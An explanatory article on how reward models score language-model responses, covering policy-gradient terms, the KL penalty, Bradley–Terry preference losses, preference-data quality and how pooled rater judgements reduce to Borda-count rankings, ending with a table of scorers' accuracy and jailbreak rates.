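# Scoring language model responses by expected quality

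## What a response score is and the quantities it is compared with

A response scorer takes a prompt and a candidate response from a language model and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers use these scores to choose among candidate responses, filter training data, and train language models by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. Most of the vocabulary for response scoring comes from this field.

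The prompt, written x, is all the text the model receives, including any earlier turns of a conversation. The response, y, is the complete text it returns. Both consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far; the software draws one, appends it and runs the model again, until the draw is a special token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, so a language model is a policy, written π. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, express the probability of a whole response as the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

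π(y | x) = π(y₀ | x) × π(y₁ | x, y₀) × π(y₂ | x, y₀, y₁) × …

A rollout is one completion drawn from the policy in this way, starting either from the bare prompt or from a partly written response.

A reward model, r(x, y), is a scorer trained on data about quality, most often human comparisons between responses. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model and adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes code for this. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is a convention. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human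 Preferences*, rescaled theirs to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model. A raw score of 1.3 means little without another score for the same prompt to compare it with.

### What developers do with scores

The simplest use of a response score, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. A developer samples n responses to one prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore takes as much computing as n responses. Papers on language models often call this "rejection sampling", but *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* points out that the name properly belongs to a different procedure in statistics.

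Filtering applies the same idea to training data. The current model writes many responses, a filter discards the poor ones, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the rest. A single response from the fine-tuned model then gains some of the quality that previously required sampling n responses. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used this method, called rejection sampling, in building its 2025 reasoning model R1. It assembled about 800,000 training examples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems, according to Lambert.

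Reinforcement learning can raise or lower the probability of each response in proportion to its score, whereas a filter only keeps or drops the response. The training algorithm can then sample new responses from the changed policy and repeat the process.

### The training loop

The modern form of the loop began with Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips, fitted a reward function to the choices people made, and trained a policy on that function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. Ziegler and colleagues then applied the method to language models, and Stiennon and colleagues used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues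 (2022) extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

For example, to train InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers, which gave the loop a sensible starting policy. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used these rankings to train a 6-billion-parameter reward model to predict which of two responses a labeler would prefer. Finally, the policy wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in each update, made high-scoring responses more likely. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

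There is a weakness in that last step. The reward model learned from responses that the starting model wrote, and as training proceeds the policy writes responses that look less and less like them. To hold the policy back, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π₀. Ziegler and colleagues trained on the modified reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

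where β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the trained policy writes twice as often as the starting model did loses β log 2, or about 0.69β. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and so the term usually goes by the name of KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for it. It keeps the policy in the range where r is valid, and it discourages the policy from settling on a few stock responses. In one of their tasks raters judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty had the further job of keeping the text coherent and on topic.

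Another remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's current outputs and repeat the training. Ziegler and colleagues compared this with using a reward model that had seen only the original model's samples. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with new judgements 71% of the time. On the style tasks, which needed far fewer labels, the new judgements made no difference.

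Practice has since changed. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as products of many rounds of training with several kinds of reward. The KL penalty has also become less common, and Lambert notes that much code for training reasoning models on checkable answers switches it off. This is probably because a program that compares an answer with a known solution does not become less reliable as the policy drifts in the way a learned score does.

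### Return, value and advantage

A reward is the number received after a particular choice. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the episode, which for text is usually the end of the response. Other applications of reinforcement learning give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ below 1, but work on language models normally sets γ to 1. Leaving aside the KL penalty, every reward before the last token is zero because a reward model scores only complete responses, so the return from any point in the response is the final score.

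Three further quantities describe what a policy can expect. Let s, the state, stand for the prompt alone or for a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the part of the response written so far. Let a be the next choice. Then:

V(s) = the expected final reward if π writes everything after s

Q(s, a) = the expected final reward if the next choice is a and π writes everything after that

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

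V is the state value, Q the action value and A the advantage. The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy makes each choice, so the advantages always average to zero under the same weights. A positive advantage means that a choice is better than the policy's average from the same state, though it may still be a poor choice.

All three depend on the policy, so they change when the policy is retrained, even if r stays fixed. A real prompt has too many possible responses to list, so in practice the state value is estimated, either by a second network trained to predict it or by averaging the rewards of several rollouts. Han and Hu describe a common method that needs no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the mean reward of the others.

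### One choice or many

The modeller decides what counts as "a choice". One option is to treat the whole response as a single action. The policy receives a prompt, picks one response out of all possible responses, and receives a score, which ends the episode. This is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, where each pull pays out once and has no effect on the next. The prompt is the context, like knowing which machine is being played. Ouyang and colleagues described their set-up as a bandit environment.

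The alternative is to treat each token as an action. The state is the prefix, and the new state is the prefix with that token appended. This is a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. The process is unusually simple for text because the transitions are deterministic, so the only randomness is in which token the policy samples.

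*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two descriptions are equivalent when γ is 1. The final score is the same in both. The KL divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the expected sum of their token-by-token divergences, so the total penalty is the same whether the algorithm applies it once at the end or in parts at each token.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) goes further, arguing that the token-level process, as developers usually set it up for language models, reduces to a bandit problem in which the question is the context, the full answer is one large action, and feedback arrives only when that action is complete. The paper concludes that GRPO, an algorithm popular for training reasoning models, then amounts to fine-tuning on filtered samples from the current policy. This correctly describes where the reward comes from, but the token-level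 view is still useful because only it has states in the middle of a response, which are needed to define the value of a half-written answer. The algorithms also reflect the choice of view. Lambert explains that methods without a value network give every token in a response the same advantage, while PPO uses a value network to give each token its own.

The bandit description also assumes that a response does not affect the next prompt. This is false in a long conversation, or when a model runs a program and reads the output. Such cases must be modelled as a process with several steps and transitions that the policy does not control.

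### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the policy has only three possible responses. Suppose also that each word is one token and that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boil it for a while." | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.26 |
| "Boil it for eight minutes." | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| "Eight minutes for firm, six for soft." | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

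In the bandit description, we only need to compute the prompt's value and the advantages. The value is the average reward, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46, and each response's advantage is its reward minus this value.

Advantages can also be computed for each token. Two of the responses begin with "Boil", and the policy writes that word with probability 0.8. The value after it is (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.35. The value before the first word is 0.46, so "Boil" has an advantage of 0.35 − 0.46 = −0.11. After "Eight" only one response is possible, so the value there is 0.9. The next two words after "Boil", "it for", have an advantage of zero because the policy has no alternative to them. The policy can then write "a", with an advantage of 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15, or "eight", with an advantage of 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. The token advantages of the vague answer add up to −0.11 − 0.15 = −0.26,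 which is the response's advantage in the table, divided among the words where the policy had alternatives.

The value after "Boil" is low because this policy usually follows the word with something unhelpful. If training taught the policy to always continue with "it for eight minutes", the value after "Boil" would rise from 0.35 to 0.6 and the value of the prompt from 0.46 to 0.66, but the reward of each complete response would not change.

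In the same example, best-of-n with n = 2 raises the expected reward from 0.46 to 0.61, because the vague answer is returned only when both samples are vague. Training can have a similar effect. The optimal policy under a KL penalty, in the form that Brown and colleagues give, multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41, and the expected reward is 0.62. Every response then has the same penalised reward, 0.54, so shifting slightly more probability toward the best one would raise the penalty as much as the reward. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weak, and the best-scoring answer takes 93% of the probability. Whether this improves the responses depends on whether that answer's score of 0.9 was accurate.

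### What "expected" averages over

V and Q are defined as averages over the ways a specified policy might complete an unfinished text. A reward model scores a finished response, so there are no continuations to average over, and it is less obvious what its score is an expectation of.

One source of variation is the people who rate responses. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the label on a given pair depended partly on who rated it. A second source is the user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their labelers had not written the prompts and might misread what a user wanted. For example, a cook who likes a runny yolk and one who likes a hard yolk can type the same question about an egg. A third source is what happens after the user gets the response. Early in the project, the labelers also marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but the team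 dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

A score of 0.6 for the response "Boil it for eight minutes" could be the share of raters who would approve of it, the chance that it suits the person who asked, or a forecast of how the egg turns out.

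## Learning scores from comparisons between responses

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a rater judged better. Comparisons can pick up differences that separate grades miss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had raters grade two responses on a five-point scale and then choose between them. When the two helpfulness grades were equal, the raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. But a pair doesn't show how good either response is, so training has to infer scores from many choices.

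### The scoring network

The small layer that turns a pretrained language model into a reward model takes a hidden state as its input. This is a list of numbers (often several thousand) that represents the text up to a given token. Normally a final layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The developer replaces that layer with a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

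r(x, y) = h · w

Here h is the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the response, and w is the list of weights. The score uses this token because the model works from left to right, so only the last hidden state reflects the whole response. Training adjusts both w and the weights of the underlying language model.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a reward model scored two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. It gave 1.23 to a short, correct answer and −0.92 to a long answer that wrongly said they build proteins. Huo and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the scores whether the first answer scored higher because it was accurate, because it was short, or both.

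The network scores each response in a pair separately, so pairs are necessary only during training. The trained model can score a single response or rank many.

### From the Bradley–Terry model to a loss

The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and assumes that

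P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item three times as strong as its opponent wins three quarters of the time. Elo ratings in chess follow the same formula on a different scale.

A network's output can be negative, so for responses we write the strength as exp(r). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(x, y₁)) gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

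where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The probability of all the labels together is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

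The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the network scores two responses 2.0 and 0.5. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is σ(2.0 − 0.5) = 0.818. The loss is −log 0.818 = 0.20 if the rater chose the first response and −log 0.182 = 1.70 if the rater chose the second. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability that the network gave to the response the rater did not choose. This is 0.18 when the label agrees with the network's prediction and 0.82 when it does not, so a label that disagrees has about four and a half times the effect. Developers usually go through the data only once because, as Lambert notes, further passes risk overfitting.

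### What the model assumes

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give a set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has one true utility. Each rater perceives that utility plus a personal error, and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between a rater's two errors has a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry model follows. If the difference has a Gaussian distribution, the older Thurstone model follows, which replaces σ with a curve of similar shape. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also obtains Bradley–Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model.

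The assumption of a single utility matters more than the shape of the curve. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of three scores can reproduce their choices.

In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one pair, which is far too little data to estimate a separate strength for each response. By contrast, when Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, used the Bradley–Terry model to rank 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, each model took part in more than 26,000 of them on average. Reward modelling still works because the network computes scores from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a network trained on fixed numerical representations of the text recovers the true reward differences as the number of pairs grows.

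Choosing which pairs to compare involves a trade-off. Raters make fewer mistakes when one response is far better than the other, but the label then gives little information about the size of the gap, because the better response wins almost every time. In a calculation by Sun and colleagues, raters label 67% of pairs correctly when responses vary little in quality, and 84% when the variance is ten times as large.

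### Scores for different prompts

Suppose we add a constant c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. The constant cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

A reward model could add 10 to the scores of all answers about boiling eggs and subtract 3 from those of all answers about mitochondria without changing any predicted preference or loss. In practice, the model uses the same weights for all prompts, which limits how erratic these offsets can be, but the pairs contain no information that would correct them. A higher score for an egg answer than for a mitochondria answer is therefore not evidence that the egg answer is better.

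The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave one set of test responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a model can pick the best of ten responses to a prompt but cannot filter training data with a fixed cut-off.

The offset doesn't affect best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. It also cancels out of advantages, since the value of the prompt contains the same constant. Comparing responses across prompts requires another step. One option is to subtract the average score of several responses that a fixed policy wrote to the same prompt. However, the result then measures how much better a response is than that policy's average, and the policy may be good at some prompts and bad at others. Another option is to train on absolute ratings.

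A third option is to have raters compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested this using a reward model in place of human raters. Scorers trained on these cross-prompt pairs selected better responses than scorers trained on same-prompt pairs, with the largest gains where the same-prompt pairs contained two responses of similar quality. However, the experiment did not test people, who may find it much harder to compare an egg recipe with a biology lesson than a program that only has to compare two scores.

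### Rankings, margins and ratings

Raters can also rank several responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. For responses with scores 2.0, 0.5 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(0.5) + exp(0)] × exp(0.5) / [exp(0.5) + exp(0)] = 0.736 × 0.622 = 0.458

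and the loss is −log 0.458 = 0.78. With two responses the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. According to Lambert, the developers of the Starling models trained their reward models this way.

OpenAI split the rankings for InstructGPT into pairs. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training batch and averaging their losses. This also stopped prompts with longer rankings from dominating training.

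A label can also record how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the score difference, with a larger m for a stronger preference:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) − m)

For the scores 2.0 and 0.5 and a margin of 3, the loss is −log σ(−1.5) = 1.70, even though the network ranked the pair correctly. Training keeps pushing the scores apart until the gap is well above the margin. Meta removed the margin term for Llama 3, and Lambert reports that this was because the improvements had diminished with scale.

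Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the ordinary loss by m instead. The example pair then has a loss of 3 × 0.20 = 0.60, or 3 × 1.70 = 5.10 if the rater chose the other response. This has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the data, and it does not require a gap of any particular size.

A network can also learn scores by regression, which doesn't require comparing pairs of responses. Raters grade each response, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the network learns to predict the grade by minimising the squared error. A predicted 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so developers can apply a fixed cut-off. However, the scale is coarse, so two responses with the same grade may still differ in quality.

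### Pairs and ratings on the same data

Before 2024 it was hard to say which approach worked better, because public datasets contained either ratings or preferences, but not both collected for comparison. Wang and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA collected both for the same prompts and responses. Three to five raters graded each of two responses to a prompt, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid.

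Even on a single pair, the raters often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each pair, the team kept the three most similar judgements and averaged them. It then dropped the 10% of pairs where these three were far apart, and another 22% where the average rounded to zero. This raised agreement to 0.88 and left 7,118 pairs.

The team trained all its scorers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The ranking accuracies below are the share of prompts on which a scorer puts the better response first, averaged over four categories.

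| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Pairs, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Pairs, loss with margin | 91.5% |
| Pairs, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Regression, then pairs with ordinary loss | 92.7% |
| Regression, then pairs with margin | 93.0% |
| Regression, then pairs with loss multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best pairwise and regression models are about equal, and that the format matters less than using all the information in the labels. The 0.3-point gap between the two models is too small to support a preference for either, especially because the team used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report.

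The gain from combining them is also modest, but the separately collected preferences seem to have added information. When the team instead derived the second-stage pairs from the ratings, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than regression alone. The team also extrapolated the weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage, which raised accuracy to 94.1%, the highest on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

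Filtering mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the team put back the pairs on which raters disagreed widely, the score of the 93.7% model fell to 92.7%, and using all the judgements for each pair lowered it to 92.3%.

### Whether the right order is enough

The Bradley–Terry loss trains a network to predict how often raters will prefer one response to another. Sun and colleagues argue that a scorer only has to put responses in the right order, which is a weaker requirement. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest score, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, such as doubling or cubing them, leaves the result unchanged.

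This allows simpler methods. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two examples, one labelled "won" and the other "lost", and trained an ordinary classifier on them. The score is the classifier's output before conversion to a probability, and it reflects how likely a response is to beat a random opponent. The method works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including decision trees, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss needs a model that can process both responses with the same weights and train on the difference between their scores.

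The team used each scorer to pick the best of 500 responses in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models and two datasets. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%. As in the cross-prompt experiment, a reward model supplied the labels, and its errors followed a formula that made mistakes more likely when two responses were close in quality. Human errors may follow other patterns, such as a shared preference for long answers. The scorers were also small models on top of fixed text representations, while developers normally retrain the whole language model.

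The argument applies better to selection than to reinforcement learning. Under a KL penalty, the trained policy depends on the size of the score differences as well as the order of the scores. In the egg example with β = 0.5, the best answer had a probability of 0.41 after training. Doubling all three rewards preserves their order but raises that probability to 0.62. Doubling β easily undoes this change, but a transformation that stretches some gaps and shrinks others is harder to undo. The size of the gaps also matters whenever a policy must trade a small improvement on many prompts against a large loss on a few.

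Direct preference optimisation trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It also uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but computes the score from the policy's own probabilities.

### The size, quality and source of preference data

By 2025, changes to the loss had brought few lasting gains, and the data looked like the main constraint. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The version with 8 billion parameters outscored all earlier open reward models, including those with 70 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks.

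The checking had two stages. In the first, people verified a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled further pairs, with similar human-verified examples in their prompts. After each round, the team trained a reward model, looked for the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved more pairs like them for labelling. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage checked the remaining millions, and language models relabelled some of the pairs whose original labels differed from the reward models' predictions.

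In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model. Many of the original labels seem to have been backwards. When the team swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in pairs that had failed the checks and added those pairs to the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

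Liu and colleagues also measured what people contributed, using the first round only. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Adding similar human-verified examples to the language models' prompts raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering with language models alone.

The working conditions of the human raters made a large difference:

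| What raters had | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 1.1 points |
| Also search engines and language models | 3.2 points |

The best "human" labels came from people who had AI assistance but remained responsible for the final judgement. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI labels alone may have given weak results because the judges available in mid-2025 were limited, and language models have improved a great deal since then. In the full project, most of the checking was automatic, and the largest gains came in the automatic stage, after people had supplied examples to guide it.

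Votes on internet forums are another source of human preferences. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) paired answers to the same question that had received different numbers of votes. They trained separate models on 800,000 pairs each from Reddit, Quora and the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The StackExchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, so preferences learned in one subject carried over to others.

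The team then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models became steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed responses. Mainly the larger models improved on questions with definite answers, and results on tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend. The team attributes this lack of a trend to its models becoming more neutral about style during training, while some of those tests favour longer or more elaborate answers.

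These results are consistent with Skywork's if "more data" means more reliable judgements. Each StackExchange pair reflects the votes of people who chose to read the question, whereas language models labelled much of the public data that Skywork collected.

Even with reliable labels, the returns from adding more comparisons diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 pairs and measured the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with each. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied both the labels and the "true" reward. The gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% as the number of pairs, M, rises from 600 to 300,000. The same formula follows from a simple model in which a policy uses comparisons to choose among responses whose quality follows a bell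 curve, because each further improvement requires finding a rarer response.

The curve fitted closely when the labels were noise-free. When a third of the labels were wrong, the fit was slightly looser, and for the smallest scorer log M fitted about as well as the curve. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 pairs per prompt, so adding pairs also added prompts, and the experiment does not show which helped. They leave testing with human preferences to future work.

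Scorers trained on AI-written labels may also learn the preferences of the model that did the labelling. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared their best scorer with an earlier Skywork model whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the difficult RewardBench subsets with human labels, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on the subsets where GPT-4 supplied the labels. This is only suggestive, because the two models also differed in other ways. But a scorer that had learned GPT-4's preferences would do better on tests labelled by GPT-4 without being better at predicting what people prefer.

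## Whose judgement the score averages

Preference datasets usually pool the choices of many people, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the response. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The clearest case is the rater's identity, but the rater's instructions, the date, and lapses of attention also count.

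### What comparisons leave out

In the paper's main example, a company runs an assistant for college applicants and asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but harms low-income students a great deal.

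The numbers below are only illustrative, because the paper gives none for this example. Utility here means how much a response is worth to a particular person.

| Users | Share | Utility of other content | Utility of grant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 2.0 |

The grant information has the higher expected utility, but if every user picks the response that is worth more to them, other content wins 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model then scores other content higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The labels would be the same if the 10 in the table were 1,000.

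When people choose less reliably, the labels do carry some information about the strength of their preferences. Suppose each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. High-income users then pick other content only 73% of the time, while low-income users almost always pick the grant. The score gap shrinks to 0.34, but other content still scores higher. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) derives a general version of this result for utilities that are linear in normally distributed features of the text, showing that training recovers a weighted average of the raters' utilities. A rater's weight is the average slope of the logistic curve at that rater's utility differences. The slope is 0.25 for a rater who is indifferent and 0.02 for one whose utilities differ by 4, so people with strong preferences get less weight.

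More comparisons can't fix this. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone in two populations of raters. In the first, response B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Raters split evenly between A and B in both populations, yet B's expected utility is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no algorithm can always rank responses by expected utility from comparisons alone.

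### Borda count and expected utility

What Bradley–Terry training recovers instead is the order given by the Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

Here P is the share of judgements that favour y, and y′ ranges over all the responses in the comparison pool, including y itself, which counts as a tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one response gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda count is higher. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of responses, and a scorer that can give each response any score.

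The proof starts from the fact that, at the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. This gives

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Borda(y)

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y against the pool, and the right side is y's actual win rate. The left side increases with r(y), and every response is compared against the same pool, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

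*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to pairs drawn from any distribution, as long as both responses come from the same one. Comparisons with responses that appear more often then count for more in the score. A language model usually writes the responses, so the score reflects how often a random rater would prefer a response to that model's other answers to the same prompt.

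Least-squares regression would instead put the grant information first, but only if all raters report their utilities on the same unlimited scale. Its best prediction for each response is the mean report, which would then be the expected utility. If ratings stopped at 4, low-income students could not report a 10, and both responses would average 0.8.

The two methods agree on the order when hidden context adds the same distribution of noise to every response. Random carelessness therefore does little harm to the ranking. Problems arise when people disagree much more about some responses than about others, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues:

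| Response | Utility to raters | Expected utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6.0 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

A has the highest expected utility, and 60% of raters prefer it to B. The fitted scores still put B first and predict that only 46% will prefer A to B, because B beats C much more often than A does.

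The order of A and B therefore depends on what else is in the pool. Without C, A would come first. It would also come first if the pool contained three paraphrases of A instead of one, with a Borda count of 0.54 against 0.52 for B. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-duplicates like these. They describe a version of the loss that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity. They also note that many developers keep only the majority label for each pair. This replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A would then come first, because it would win both of its contests.

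Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, which weakens even the guarantees that Borda count offers. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a scorer restricted to a linear function of fixed text features can rank the worse of two responses higher even when every rater agrees which is better.

Expected utility is not obviously a better target than Borda count. Borda count limits the influence of any one person, whereas a few people with extreme preferences can dominate an average of utilities. But Borda count also favours responses that most people find acceptable, and critics say it rewards blandness. Developers could choose how to combine preferences if they asked raters for slightly more. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each rater are enough, under certain conditions, to recover the distribution of preferences, and a developer could then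 optimise for any combination rule.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, predicts a range of utilities for each response. In its mean-and-variance form, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers the first of two responses is

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

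where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the categorical form, the network gives probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. The probability of a preference is then the total probability of all combinations in which the first score is higher, with ties counting half. Both forms train on ordinary preference pairs.

The network can learn the spread because a divisive response wins at similar rates against stronger and weaker responses. In the table above, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, even though B is clearly stronger than C. A wide distribution for A fits this pattern, but no single score does. The estimate of the spread depends on the assumed form of the distribution. The formula also treats the two utilities as independent, although the same rater judges both responses.

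The spread leads to a measure of how much hidden context matters across a dataset:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of s²)

An r² of 1 means that the text accounts for all the variation in utility, and lower values mean that hidden context accounts for more of it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The harmlessness prompts mostly asked for something harmful, so the scorer could infer the objective from the prompt. To hide the objective, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite one. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human raters, it agreed with their labels 63% of the time.

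The scorers, built on Llama-2-7B, then rated 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher. The risk-averse versions rank responses by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution instead of the mean.

| Scorer | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
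|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
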